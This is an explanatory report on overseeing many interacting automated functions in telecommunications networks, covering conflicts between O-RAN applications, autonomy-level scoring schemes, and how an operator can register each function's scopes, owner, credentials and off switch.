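# Oversight of many interacting automated functions in telecommunications networks

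## Automated functions in a telecommunications network and how they come to affect one another

Telecommunications operators use software for much of the routine work of running their networks. Programs switch base stations off at night, move phones out of crowded cells and restart failed servers. In Germany, they have also prepared the mobile network for Christmas markets since November 2025. An automated function is any software that changes network settings or resources by itself, from a short script to an AI agent. Operators run many of these functions at once, often on the same equipment, and a change made by one can disrupt another's work even when neither is faulty.

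### The parts of a network and the people who run it

The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and their controllers, which connect phones and other devices by radio. Each base station serves one or more cells, and each cell transmits on one or more carriers, which are bands of radio frequencies. The transport network consists of the routers and links that carry traffic between the base stations and the core. The core checks subscribers' identities, sets up calls and data sessions, and passes traffic on to the internet and other networks. Much of a modern core is software running on a cloud platform of general-purpose servers, as is part of the base station in some networks. Management systems collect measurements and alarms from all these parts and send settings back.

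Engineers plan capacity and tune the radio settings, while staff in an operations centre watch the alarms and repair faults. Most of them specialise in one part of the network, and the standards divide the work in a similar way. The main standards body for mobile networks is the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP). Its management architecture, which iTecSpec's *5 Architecture reference model* reproduces, treats the radio network and the core as separate domains, and each can run its own control loops.

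*Autonomous Networks* (Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a white paper for the industry association TM Forum, describes people handing over the execution of changes to systems first, then monitoring, analysis and decision-making, and finally the setting of goals. The grades of network autonomy that operators use, from 0 to 5, are based on this order.

### One control loop, step by step

Many automated functions are closed control loops. ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Management Aspects of Closed Control Loops* (2025), the European edition of a 3GPP specification, defines such a loop as a management function that monitors and controls a set of network objects and "operates without any intervention from a human operator", except perhaps for its initial configuration. The loop repeatedly collects data, analyses them, decides on an action and executes it.

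Mobility load balancing, a function that moves phones between neighbouring cells, is an example of the cycle. It collects load figures for a cell and its neighbours. Its analysis shows that the cell is nearly full while a neighbouring cell has room. It decides to lower the cell's handover offset, a setting that shifts the point at which phones pass from one cell to the next. The execution step, which the specification keeps separate from the decision, turns that decision into commands the equipment accepts. The function then measures the load again and lowers the offset further if the cell is still too full. iTecSpec's *4.1.2 Centralized SON*, a copy of another 3GPP specification, treats this last check as a fifth step, in which the function evaluates whether it has solved the problem.

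The check covers only what the function measures. ETSI's text distinguishes the objects a loop measures, the objects it changes, and the objects and outcomes its changes influence. The third group can be much wider than the first. Earlier handovers relieve a crowded cell, but they can also break connections, which a second function, mobility robustness optimisation, is meant to keep rare. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, describes how the robustness function can respond to these failures by making handovers stricter, which makes the crowded cell harder to relieve, so that the two functions work against each other for several cycles. The functions exchange no messages, but each changes the network in ways that show up as a problem in the other's measurements.

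### From fixed scripts to language-model agents

The simplest automated functions measure nothing. Boasman-Patel and colleagues give the periodic shutdown of base stations as an example of automation, and a script can do this on a fixed schedule. It will switch a site off at one in the morning even on the night of a festival.

Self-organising network (SON) functions react to network conditions. Mobility robustness optimisation, for example, adjusts handover settings to reduce the number of failed radio links. These functions arrived with 4G, and operators typically got them from the company that supplied their base stations.

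Open RAN is an architecture that lets an operator buy the parts of a radio network, and the software that controls them, from different suppliers. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) explains that the architecture divides the base station into a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit, and connects these through open interfaces to two RAN intelligent controllers (RICs), which host control applications. The non-real-time controller handles decisions that take longer than one second, and its applications are called rApps. The near-real-time controller handles decisions that take between 10 milliseconds and one second, and its applications are called xApps.

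rApps often run much slower than the one-second limit. RCR Wireless News' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025) gives their usual interval as minutes to hours, which suits work such as improving energy efficiency or coverage. According to Ericsson, an rApp sends its requests to the operator's management platform through a standard interface, R1, rather than adjusting the radio equipment directly. An xApp works closer to the traffic. One xApp in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) saves energy by giving each slice (a share of the network set aside for one class of service) fewer resource blocks (the small units of radio capacity that a base station allocates). A third kind, the dApp, acts in less than 10 milliseconds. Fujitsu lists its tasks as scheduling, shaping radio beams and modulation, and notes that current specifications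 lack clear mechanisms for control loops this fast.

Functions can conflict because they run at different speeds. Wadud and colleagues point out that an xApp can contradict a policy set by an rApp before the rApp has time to update it.

On the cloud platform, an orchestrator such as Kubernetes starts more copies of a program when load rises and replaces copies that fail. It manages processors and memory and has no direct measure of radio quality, although the software it moves may be part of a base station or the core network.

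The newest automated functions are language-model agents. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, built on Google's Gemini models, uses several agents in sequence. According to the company's Anne Geelen, the first agent searches public sources, including social media, for coming events and estimates their size and location. A second compares the expected crowd with the capacity of nearby antennas, monitors them and recommends measures. A third carries out the measures by reallocating resources or adjusting configurations, and documents what it did and what happened. The system follows the same steps as the load balancer, but its inputs also include public web content, such as festival announcements.

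### When every function works and the service worsens

Wadud and colleagues give an example with only two functions. An energy-saving xApp switches off one of a cell's carriers, which leaves less capacity for a quality-of-service xApp that is meant to keep throughput high in the same cell.

Suppose the cell has two carriers with 100 resource blocks each, and phones are using 90 of the 200. The energy-saving function switches the second carrier off. The remaining 100 blocks still cover the demand, and power consumption falls. Then a football match ends nearby and demand rises to 120 blocks. A sixth of the demand goes unserved and throughput drops. The quality function detects the drop and gives more blocks to the users with the worst service, but it has to take those blocks from other users in the cell. It receives no data about the switched-off carrier, so it cannot identify why its results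 have worsened.

Power consumption has fallen by the energy-saving function's next measurement, as its designers intended. The quality function is delivering the best quality it can with the one remaining carrier. An engineer who examined either function alone would find nothing to correct. A designer could improve the outcome by making the energy-saving function switch the carrier back on once load passes a threshold. That threshold would determine how much throughput the operator gives up to save a given amount of electricity, a choice that affects both functions but is set in only one.

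The carrier example is only an illustration, but researchers have run experiments on similar pairs. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) reports a simulation in which an energy-saving xApp lowered transmit power and throughput fell below the level promised in the service agreement. It stayed there for ten seconds, the delay the researchers had set before their detection software could respond.

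The harm a conflict causes is less predictable. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* pairs an energy-saving xApp with one that maximises throughput. The two allocated resource blocks very differently, but differed less in throughput and in the amount of data waiting to be sent. Some of the harm may also pass without intervention. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) simulates an energy-saving xApp and a coverage xApp that make opposite requests for transmit power. A method that could tolerate a conflict or wait, instead of always intervening, made 30% fewer unnecessary interventions. A disagreement over a setting is therefore a reason to check the service, but does not by itself show that customers have been harmed.

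### Who could see and control the functions

Conflicts of this kind existed before automation. In the first mobile networks, engineers set the parameters by hand and could ask one another about their changes. Wadud and colleagues recount that these engineers dealt with competing objectives by retuning the network from time to time.

3GPP began to define self-organising functions in 2008, according to *The Next Decade of Telecommunications Artificial Intelligence* (2021). According to *From 4G to 5G* (2017), Release 8 of the standards covered self-configuration, such as the installation of new equipment. Release 9 added load balancing and handover optimisation, and Release 10 added coverage and capacity optimisation and the detection of failed cells. Korhonen (2024), in *Self-Organising Networks (SON)*, published by 3GPP, explains that the standards may list the measurements a function uses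 as input but leave its contents to whoever implements it.

The vendor therefore held the knowledge of how the functions worked. Wadud and colleagues rate the ability to enforce a decision between SON functions as high, because a single company wrote them all and could list every interaction. But even if a vendor knew all of its own functions, an operator could not necessarily see all of them in one place. Ericsson describes how AT&T, the American operator, merged four separate management platforms into one and moved "disparate SON functionalities" onto it.

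Researchers next replaced the fixed rules with learning functions under a central controller, a design they call the cognitive autonomous network. One vendor still supplies everything, and the controller can still impose a decision, but the functions are harder to inspect. Each one learns for itself how a setting affects its target, so nobody can list every possible conflict at the design stage. Wadud and colleagues add that functions trained separately may each arrive at a sensible policy and still perform poorly together. Their survey finds that the evidence on both SON and cognitive networks comes mainly from simulation.

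Open RAN then divided ownership of the automated functions among companies. Network operators founded the O-RAN Alliance in 2018 to write the specifications, which allow an operator to run applications from companies that have never seen each other's code. Wadud and colleagues rate enforcement in this setting as low. Because the platform cannot rely on a shared design, it has to intercept competing instructions at the interfaces between components. Otherwise, when two xApps set the same parameter in the same cell, the later instruction replaces the earlier one, and the application that sent the earlier one is not notified.

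The survey cites controllers sized for "potentially hundreds of xApps" and a 2024 count by analysts of more than 50 independent vendors building applications. These figures describe what the industry is preparing for. AT&T (2025) dates the first use of another company's rApp on any operator's live network to July 2025, so operators have little experience running mixed sets of applications.

Language-model agents again change what an operator can know about its automated functions, partly for the better. Deutsche Telekom designed its RAN Guardian agent itself and has the agent's record of its actions. But the operator can no longer tell from a list of rules what the function will do, because that depends on how a model interprets events and measurements. The company's figures suggest restrained use so far. Geelen's *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*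 reports just over 100 corrective actions in the first month. During the Carnival season of February 2026, 611 mobile sites served some 130 large events, and the agent adjusted the five sites that reached peak load. The figures do not cover how other functions at those sites responded, which matters because the operator also has AI systems that retune the mobile network throughout the day, according to RCR Wireless News' *Deutsche Telekom's OpenAI partnership has scaled from pilot to full production* (2026).

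The agents are also covering more of the network. MINDR, a successor to RAN Guardian, covers the radio, transport and core networks together, and the company planned its first production releases for later in 2026. TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* reports that Deutsche Telekom has a team that reviews what the agents do, but that the company lets them make most decisions themselves. Critical changes still require human approval, according to *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, October 2026).

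### Overseeing one function and overseeing the set

An operator can supervise a single function much as it would a contractor, by setting its target and limits, checking whether it kept to them, and switching it off if it did not. Those steps would not have caught the switched-off carrier, because catching it requires knowing which functions act on the same cell, which function's change preceded the drop in throughput, and which target should be relaxed.

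The standards treat supervision and coordination as separate jobs. Sprecher (2021), in *The recently released ETSI ZSM specification on closed-loop enablers*, describes one set of services that people use to create, configure and supervise loops, and another that loops use to coordinate with each other. She calls coordination essential where loops depend on each other or can interfere. She also expects loops to need less human supervision as they show that they work well in operation. That is reasonable for a function working alone, but when several functions share a cell, each newly installed one changes the conditions under which the others built their good record, so that record becomes weaker evidence of how they will behave.

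The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of functions. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* functions, or 45 for ten functions and 4,950 for a hundred. The functions in most pairs will never interact, because they act on different cells or unrelated settings, but the operator has to find out which ones do. Research helps most with this in the radio network. All 106 papers in the survey by Wadud and colleagues concern it, and their results do not show how functions interact in the transport network, the core or the cloud platform.

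Boasman-Patel and colleagues called in 2019 for an arbitration policy that makes clear who holds the decision rights, which conditions lead to which actions, and where in the network the policy applies. For the cell with the missing carrier, someone at the operator would have to decide how much throughput to give up for a given saving in electricity, because neither function measures both.

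## Rating how autonomous a network is

Operators grade network autonomy on a scale from Level 0, where people do all the work of running the network, to Level 5, where software does all of it. TM Forum's six levels date from 2019, according to Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), and 3GPP published its own version in the early 2020s. Operators quote their levels in announcements and strategies, and 81% of them aim for Level 4 or above by 2030, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026).

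An autonomy level describes how people and software divide the work. Someone overseeing the software also needs to know how much damage it could do, whether it makes good decisions, and how its functions affect one another.

### Six levels and five kinds of task

3GPP's specification TS 28.100 sorts the work of running a network into five kinds of task, which 3GPP's *Concepts and background* defines. Four match the steps of a control loop: awareness (collecting and cleaning data), analysis (including predicting problems), decision and execution. The fifth, intent handling, turns a goal from the operator or a customer into instructions for the other four, and reports whether the network has met the goal.

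3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* assigns each kind of task at each level to people, the system or both. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) makes the same assignments but uses different names for the levels.

| Level | In short | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People run everything, with monitoring tools to help | People | People | People | People | People |
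| 1 | Software does set, repetitive jobs | Shared | Shared | People | People | People |
| 2 | Software makes the changes and helps to find faults, by fixed rules | System | Shared | Shared | People | People |
| 3 | Software runs whole loops in some parts of the network, under policies that people can reprogram | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4 | Software predicts problems and decides what to do, across several parts of the network | System | System | System | System | Shared |
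| 5 | Software does everything, for every service and every part of the network | System | System | System | System | System |

Each kind of task contains several smaller ones. 3GPP's *Generic classification of autonomous network level* splits network optimisation into ten smaller tasks. At Level 1 the system collects some of the data and applies adjustments that people have specified. At Level 2 it also identifies problems and traces their causes, using criteria that people supply. At Level 3 it also predicts where service will deteriorate, works out possible adjustments and chooses among them, again within rules that people wrote. At Level 4 people supply the goal and some guidance on how to translate it.

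The "shared" entries cover very different arrangements. 3GPP does not specify how people and the system collaborate, because that depends on the scenario. It describes a shared decision at Level 3 as one where the system handles part of the decision tasks automatically under human-defined rules. An operator could mark its decisions as shared whether its engineers approve every change or its software changes settings all night within preset limits. These two cases differ in the approval settings of each function, which the level does not record. 3GPP gives the highest authority to decisions that a person has reviewed at every level, including Level 5, but this rule does not require anyone to review them.

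The definitions can also put the same simple function at different levels. One example is a load balancer that lowers a cell's handover offset whenever load passes a fixed threshold. It fits well with TM Forum's description of Level 2 as closed-loop operation through statically configured rules. In 3GPP's text, a Level 2 system only helps people close the loop, and the system does not close it automatically until Level 3.

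The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, rates "intelligence" instead of autonomy. Its *Framework for evaluating intelligence levels of future networks including IMT-2020* (Y.3173, 2020) covers 5G and later networks and applies its method to five cases, including radio coverage and tracing alarms to their cause. A later recommendation, M.3385, covers all of network operations, including planning and billing. Japan's telecommunications standards committee, TTC, has adopted it as a national standard.

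TTC's *Intelligence levels evaluation framework of artificial intelligence enhanced telecom operation and management* (2026) scores each task from 1 to 5 by the kind of rules the software follows. A task scores 1 if people do it by hand and the system helps record the result. It scores 2 if the system follows static rules and 3 if it follows policies that can be reconfigured as it runs. It scores 4 if an AI engine supports more flexible policies, and 5 if the AI engine writes and revises the policies by itself.

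### From a questionnaire to a number

TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology* (IG1252, 2023) divides an operating process into sub-processes and tasks and sets criteria for scoring them. Operators found this slow to do themselves, so TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Level Evaluation Tool (ANLET)* (2024) set out a way to generate ready-made questionnaires from the standards.

An assessor first chooses a scenario, which combines a type of operation with a part of the network, such as fault management in the radio access network. The questionnaire then divides the scenario into the five kinds of task, and each of those into capabilities. Awareness, for instance, includes collecting data and filtering out redundant alarms.

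Each capability has a question with four possible answers. For data collection, the answers from best to worst are that the system gathers alarms, configuration data and performance data automatically; that it does so by rules people have defined; that people select which items to collect; and that people gather the data themselves, using the system as a tool. In TM Forum's published sample questions, data collection and alarm filtering each count for 5% of the total. The assessor multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results to get the level.

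An average of this kind can hide a weak task. Suppose a fault-management scenario has five equally weighted tasks. Applying a repair scores 5, collecting data and finding the cause score 4 each, choosing the repair scores 3, and checking that service has recovered scores 1. The average is 3.4, the same as for a network that scored 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3. But in the first network, an engineer has to check almost every repair by hand, and a repair that makes things worse will stay in place until someone checks it.

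Such a score is realistic. GSMA's *Making autonomous networks real* (2026) reports an assessment of 3.4 for Vodafone's management of faults and incidents across domains. An operator would tell an overseer much more by publishing its lowest task score beside the average. This would also remove the temptation to improve a highly automated task instead of the manual one, since raising a task from 4 to 5 improves the average as much as raising the manual task from 1 to 2.

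Unequal weights can hide more. M.3385 gives its calculation in full:

*L* = Σ (*d* × *s* × *t* × *S*)

Here *S* is a task's score, *t* is its weight within a subgroup of tasks, *s* is the subgroup's weight within one of the five kinds of task, and *d* is the weight of that kind. The sum runs over all the tasks. In an illustrative example, the troubleshooting part of a 5G management system has fifteen tasks and scores 3.47. Analysis accounts for 48% of the weight, data collection 26%, decision 11%, intent handling 10% and execution 5%.

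One of the fifteen tasks is to simulate a proposed remedy before applying it. It scores 2 and carries 34% of the weight for decision, or 3.7% of the overall grade. Deciding whether to go ahead also scores 2 and carries 0.8% of the overall grade. These two tasks are the last chance to stop a harmful change, but together they make up less than 5% of the grade. If the operator raised the simulation score from 2 to a perfect 5, the network's level would rise only from 3.47 to 3.58.

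The weights come from pairwise comparisons, using the analytic hierarchy process. The assessor judges how much more important each item is than each of the others, takes the geometric mean of those ratios for each item, and scales the results to add up to one. TTC then requires a check that the judgements are consistent. The check can detect circular rankings, such as analysis above decision, decision above execution, and execution above analysis, but not an assessor's consistent undervaluing of testing. In the example, swapping the weights of analysis and decision while keeping every score the same lowers the level from 3.47 to 3.10.

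### Where operators stand

TM Forum's assessments began with fault management. In 2024, two dozen operators used its questionnaires to assess theirs, and most scored between Level 2 and Level 3. Vangjeli (2025), in *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics*, counted 17 scenarios by November 2025 and added an average for faults in IP networks, the routers that carry internet traffic. The consultancy Bain has analysed self-assessments of fault management and other work by 45 operators from 2024 to 2026.

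| Scenario | Average level | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fault management, radio access network | 2.8 | TM Forum |
| Fault management, core network | 2.5 | TM Forum |
| Fault management, IP network | 2.4 | Vangjeli |
| Core network stability | 3.5 | TM Forum |
| Energy efficiency, service assurance and network optimisation | 3.9 | Bain |
| Change management | 1.9 | Bain |

Change management covers adjustments to equipment and configuration from start to finish, including new services and upgrades. Bain attributes the low scores to old management systems, equipment from several vendors and data scattered across departments. The gap between 1.9 and 3.9 creates an oversight problem because engineers still plan and carry out many changes themselves, on networks where energy-saving and optimisation loops are also changing settings. An engineer preparing an upgrade needs to know what those loops will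 do in the meantime.

Asian operators averaged 3.56, higher than those in the Middle East and Africa, Europe and Latin America. No North American operator took part. Bain also found that the average across all assessed scenarios rose by about 1.1 points between 2024 and 2025, to 3.7. But operators choose which scenarios to assess, so a shift towards subjects that score well, such as energy efficiency, could explain some of the rise. Repeated assessments of the same scenario are firmer evidence. AIS, a Thai operator, had a validated score of 3.2 for faults in its radio network in October 2024 and 3.8 in November 2025.

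Whole networks score lower than these selected scenarios. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports on a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, published in March 2026. Of the respondents, 21% rated their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, written with TM Forum in 2025, gives an average level of 1.9 across network domains and puts 6% of operators at Level 4. By contrast, 20% of the operators surveyed for Bain's *Accelerating autonomous networks* reported Level 4 or 5 in selected domains.

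The surveys are hard to reconcile. TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3, while a study by the consultancy Accenture, which Fierce Network also cites, puts 79% of them at Level 0 or 1. Respondents grade their own companies and have no agreed way to combine the ratings of many scenarios into one figure. 3GPP calls a whole network's level a "comprehensive reflection" of the levels of its parts but gives no formula.

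The number of Level 4 certificates is growing. By June 2026, TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators, each for one operation in one domain, according to Telecoms Tech News. One went to NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, for a system that handles atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and slows fixed wireless connections. Its supplier, Ericsson (2026), says an AI agent predicts the loss of speed, finds the cause, applies a remedy and reverses the remedy if necessary. The system received the highest available answer in all eight capability areas, which gave it a level of 4.0.

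The validation covers a single service, and the claim that no person intervenes applies to "the standard operational flow". An overseer would want to know how often events fall outside that flow and who is on duty when they do. Telecoms Tech News cites research by the firm TeckNexus on 50 operators, none of which had removed the human reviewer from handling exceptions.

Announcements can obscure such limits. TelecomTV's *DNB and Ericsson secure TM Forum's world-first validation of Level 4 autonomy* says TM Forum validated the 5G network of DNB, a Malaysian operator, although the score is for managing throughput. Executives at Blue Planet, which sells automation software, told Fierce Network that operators claim more autonomy in public than they admit to in private. They said one very large North American carrier had acknowledged being somewhere between Levels 1 and 2.

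Gabriele Di Piazza, one of those executives, argues that automating a single function is not Level 4, because Level 4 should span planning, service delivery and assurance. Both sides can cite TM Forum's texts. Its table applies Level 4 to "select scenarios", which supports certificates like NBN's, while its description of the level refers to a complicated environment across several domains.

### The case for a common scale

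Before the questionnaires existed, operators assessed themselves by their own methods. TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks Levels Evaluation Whitepaper* (2024) describes a growing demand for comparison with other companies. Bain ranks the lack of a common measure among the biggest barriers to investment, because without one many operators could not tell where to spend or how much. Bain also reports that the questionnaires gave one Asian operator's engineers, customer-service staff, IT department and vendors a shared language to discuss automation.

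Andy Tiller of TM Forum argues in *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment* that operators reduce the risk of investing by pooling what they know. A shared scenario makes this practical because an operator that scores 2.5 for faults in its core network can find one that scores 3.6 and ask how it got there, task by task.

Operators can also use the scale to decide where to stop automating. Roberto Kung of the French operator Orange told the IBM Institute for Business Value that his company decides the right level for each domain and sees no sense in forcing Level 4 everywhere. The institute found that many domains stay at Level 3 because data gaps or regulatory limits outweigh the return from going further.

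Autonomy ratings are comparable only if assessors score networks the same way. Qian Bing, a research director at China Telecom, predicted in late 2024 that every operator would reach Level 4 by 2025 if operators assessed themselves without external review. TM Forum responded to such concerns with a validation service, which it announced in June 2025 in *New AN Level assessment service validates progress toward Level 4*. Evaluators must complete training before submitting an assessment, and operators receive an independently audited result.

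Validation does not fix the questionnaires, which TM Forum judged too subjective and too high-level in its March 2026 survey report and is now revising. Until then, two validated scores for the same scenario are worth comparing, but a ranking of regions deserves less confidence because the operators in it assessed different things and mostly graded themselves.

### What a level leaves out

3GPP and TM Forum grade autonomy by who does a task, and ITU's M.3385 grades it by the kind of rules behind the task. None of the three accounts for possible harm, such as the number of customers a wrong action would affect or the time needed to undo it. A function that adjusts one wireless service and a function that reconfigures an operator's entire core could both be at Level 4, though an error in the second could disconnect every subscriber. 3GPP distinguishes automation within one piece of equipment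 from automation across several domains, but only to describe how difficult the automation is. Legal risk classes are meant to grade systems by the harm they might do.

Some of TM Forum's designs take danger into account. For example, its Level 4 target for fault management keeps a person in the process to review high-risk commands. An operator could therefore reach Level 4 with a sensible list of commands that need review or with a very short one, so an overseer would have to ask for the list.

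A level also does not measure the quality of decisions. A system that automatically removes redundant alarms could get the top answer to the sample question on alarm filtering even if it also removed important ones. TM Forum measures results separately with "key effectiveness indicators", such as the average time to repair a fault and the share of major changes that succeed at the first attempt.

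Vangjeli, who works for TM Forum, writes that the link between autonomy and measurable business outcomes "remains fragile", but some cases are encouraging. China Mobile reports that reaching Level 4 in its operations centres cut the average time to repair faults and resolve complaints by 30%, according to Fierce Network. The IBM Institute for Business Value reports that the Danish operator TDC NET used about 5% less energy per gigabyte with a Level 4 energy-saving system. An overseer can learn more from results like these than from the level, although other changes in the same period may have contributed to them. The energy figure also doesn't show how throughput changed in the cells where the system saved power.

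Oversight can get harder as the M.3385 score rises. A static rule scores 2, and a person can read it and work out what the software will do. Policies that an AI engine writes and revises by itself score 5, and nobody can read them in advance. Di Piazza makes the related point that operators, who used to validate their machine-learning models over time, have to rebuild that trust from the start with AI agents that generate their own configurations.

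The scales are weakest on how functions affect one another. M.3385 requires the tasks in an assessment to be independent, with no overlap. This prevents an assessor from counting the same work twice, but it leaves little room for problems that arise only between functions. Among the fifteen tasks in the troubleshooting example, the closest to addressing such problems is one that schedules competing goals by priority. It carries 2.1% of the total weight and scores 2. The simulation step could also reveal a conflict if it included the other functions.

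TM Forum acknowledges the gap, warning in its blueprint that a Level 4 system may be unable to resolve "conflicts between multiple automatic closed-loop objectives". The two functions that shared the cell with the switched-off carrier could each score 4.0 in their own scenarios. The operator would then accurately report an average of 4.0, even though the cell would still run short of capacity when the football match began.

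TM Forum expects machines at Level 5 to generate their own goals and settle trade-offs, such as between customer experience and carbon footprint, but it expects some operators will never hand over that choice. Its timetable puts autonomous loops within single domains in 2025 to 2027, and collaboration among several agents across domains in 2028 to 2030. An operator following this timetable would run highly autonomous functions side by side for some years before it had software to coordinate them. Until then, its staff would have to settle conflicts between the functions.

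## Listing every automated function and what it can change

An operator's equipment inventory lists its base stations, routers and servers, but not the automated functions that change their settings. Operators can't work out either list from the other, because a function can act on thousands of cells, and many functions can act on the same cell. ETSI's *Management Aspects of Closed Control Loops* (3GPP TS 28.567, 2025) mentions an operator that requests an energy-saving loop for 10,000 cells. The equipment inventory would list every one of those cells but might not list the loop.

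The operator needs a register that lists each automated function, what it can change, who owns it and how to switch it off.

### Finding the functions

Management platforms are the easiest place to start because they keep lists of the applications they host. Under TS 28.567, a client can also query the management system for details of all its closed control loops. The results cover only loops that follow the standard, and an operator with several platforms has to query each one.

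Features inside the equipment are harder to list because a base station can adjust its own power or handovers without any outside application. ETSI's specification *Closed-Loop Automation* (ZSM 009-1, 2021) excludes loops that run entirely inside the equipment. Engineers have to read the active features and licences from the equipment itself. A vendor's product pages can show them what to look for, but not which features are active in their network.

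On a cloud platform, Kubernetes has built-in controllers, and engineers can add others, which are confusingly called "operators". A controller needs a record if it can move or restart software that belongs to a base station or the core. Administrators can list the installed controllers and the permissions of each controller's account.

Engineers' scripts are the hardest to find. A script may run from a forgotten server under the login of someone who has since changed jobs. The search has to cover scheduled tasks, code repositories and every account that can write to the network. Asking the engineers also helps, and they are more likely to report a script if registering it takes ten minutes and does not get it shut down immediately.

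The record for a language-model agent should list the tools and accounts the agent can use. If the agent can write and run code, it can create new scripts, and each script that keeps running needs its own record.

A practical rule is to keep one record for each thing the operator can switch off separately. For Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, one record with several components is enough if all its agents stop together. TS 28.567 allows for this with "closed-box" loops, whose internal parts the operator cannot access. The operator can manage these loops through their external controls, including those that define their scopes.

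### The loop object and its four scopes

TS 28.567 represents each loop as an object in the management system, just as it would a cell or a base station. Attached to the loop are one or more scope objects, each of which names a set of network objects, the relevant settings or measurements, and the outcomes wanted there. The procedure for registering a loop uses four scopes:

- The **measurement scope** is where the loop collects its data.
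- The **target scope** relates to the loop's purpose.
- The **control scope** is the set of objects and settings that the loop can change.
- The **impact scope** is everything its changes influence, including outcomes such as coverage.

The published text's main list of scopes also includes a "desired impact scope" and a "monitored scope", and the text defines the control scope twice. 3GPP's *Rel 19 CR TS 28.567 clarification on CCL scopes*, a request to change the specification, notes that the lists in different clauses do not match. The machine-readable model, 3GPP's *CCL NRM*, has since been updated to version 19.2.0. An operator that builds its register on the standard should record which version it used.

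The loop object also holds a priority from 1 to 10, the metrics the loop is meant to improve and the conditions under which it may act. Optional fields list the functions that should run before the loop and set whether it carries out its decisions, only recommends them or does nothing.

The object's table of fields has no entry for an owner, vendor, software version, credentials or last test. Software can manage a loop without this information, but an engineer dealing with a fault needs to know whom to call and whether anyone has tested the version now running.

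ZSM 009-1 supplies some of what is missing. Its model has one list for the types of equipment a loop can manage and another for the particular items it has to manage. Separate lists are useful because a load balancer deployed in two cells may be capable of running in every cell in the country. The model also lists the capabilities that each component of a loop takes from elsewhere, which helps the operator start recording dependencies. TM Forum has its own model, *IG1220F Closed Loop Concept, Information and Data Model v2.0.0*. An operator whose suppliers follow different models will have to translate them into a common record.

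### From design to retirement

ZSM 009-1 divides the life of a loop into four phases.

| Phase | What happens | What the register needs |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Designers set the loop's goal and limits | Owner, purpose and intended scopes |
| Commissioning | The management system creates, registers and configures the loop | Identifier, version, credentials and actual scopes |
| Operation | The operator activates the loop, monitors and updates it, and eventually deactivates it | Current state, changes of version and test results |
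| Decommissioning | The management system terminates the loop and removes its registration | Date of retirement and any settings left behind |

A loop that a supplier assembled in advance enters this life cycle at commissioning. The specification does not cover the loop's preparation, so the operator has to ask the supplier for its design limits.

During operation, an authorised person can activate or deactivate the loop, or pause it at points its designers have built in. A pause after the analysis step, for example, holds back the loop's findings until someone lets it continue. A pause can have a time limit, after which the loop resumes or stops, as the operator has configured it. The operator can also disable a single action and leave the rest of the loop running, but terminating the loop is irreversible.

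TS 28.567 has a simpler switch. The operator sets a loop to "locked" (the default) or "unlocked", which determines whether anyone may use it. A separate field, which the operator cannot set, shows whether the loop is able to run, so a working loop can still be locked.

A loop's recorded phase can be misleading on its own, because a software upgrade takes place within the operation phase and can change the loop's behaviour without changing its recorded phase. After a loop is terminated, the programs that supplied its steps may still exist. When a function retires, its owner should withdraw its credentials and check the settings it last applied, since a setting such as antenna tilt will stay where the function left it.

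Records of retired functions are worth keeping for the same reason. TS 28.567 allows a report on a loop to outlast the loop and provides for a history of past loops, including the targets they missed and the actions they took in response.

### A complete record

The record below describes an invented load balancer that acts on two cells, A and B. It combines fields from both specifications with others that an operator would have to add.

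| Field | Entry | Origin of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | North region, LB-07 | ZSM 009-1 |
| Owner | Radio optimisation team; on-call number | Added |
| Vendor and version | Vendor X, version 4.2 | Added |
| Phase and state | In operation; unlocked | Both |
| Measurement scope | Load in cells A, B, C and D | TS 28.567 |
| Target scope | Load below 80% in cells A and B | TS 28.567 |
| Control scope | Handover offset in cells A and B, from −4 to 0 dB | TS 28.567 |
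| Impact scope | Load and handover failures in cells A, B, C and D | TS 28.567 |
| Mode | Carries out its own decisions | TS 28.567 |
| Priority | 4 out of 10 | Both |
| Timescale | Acts every 15 minutes; load responds within seconds | Added |
| Credentials | Own account; can write handover offsets throughout the north region | Added |
| Dependencies | Load data from the regional collector; runs after energy saving | Both |
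| Off switch | Lock in the management platform; offsets keep their last values | Added |
| Last test | 12 May, version 4.1, alongside the energy-saving function | Added |

Two entries should worry the owner. The last test was of version 4.1, but the network is running version 4.2. The account can also write to every cell in the region, although the function needs to change only two. A programming error could therefore change hundreds of cells outside the control scope. "What it can change" has to mean everything the function's credentials allow, and the owner should narrow those credentials to match the declared scope.

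The list needs to record what the off switch does as well as whether one exists. Locking this function stops further changes but does not restore the earlier offsets, so an engineer who locks it during a fault may see no improvement.

### Comparing two records

Suppose the same region has a handover function, HR-03, which changes the handover offsets of cells B and C to keep their handover failures below 2%. ETSI uses similar targets in an example of two conflicting loops, where the offset can swing between a small negative value and a small positive one.

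The register can flag this pair before either function acts. Write each scope as a set of pairs, such as (cell B, handover offset), and look for pairs that appear in both records:

*C*(LB-07) ∩ *C*(HR-03) = {(B, offset)}

*I*(LB-07) ∩ *T*(HR-03) = {(B, handover failures), (C, handover failures)}

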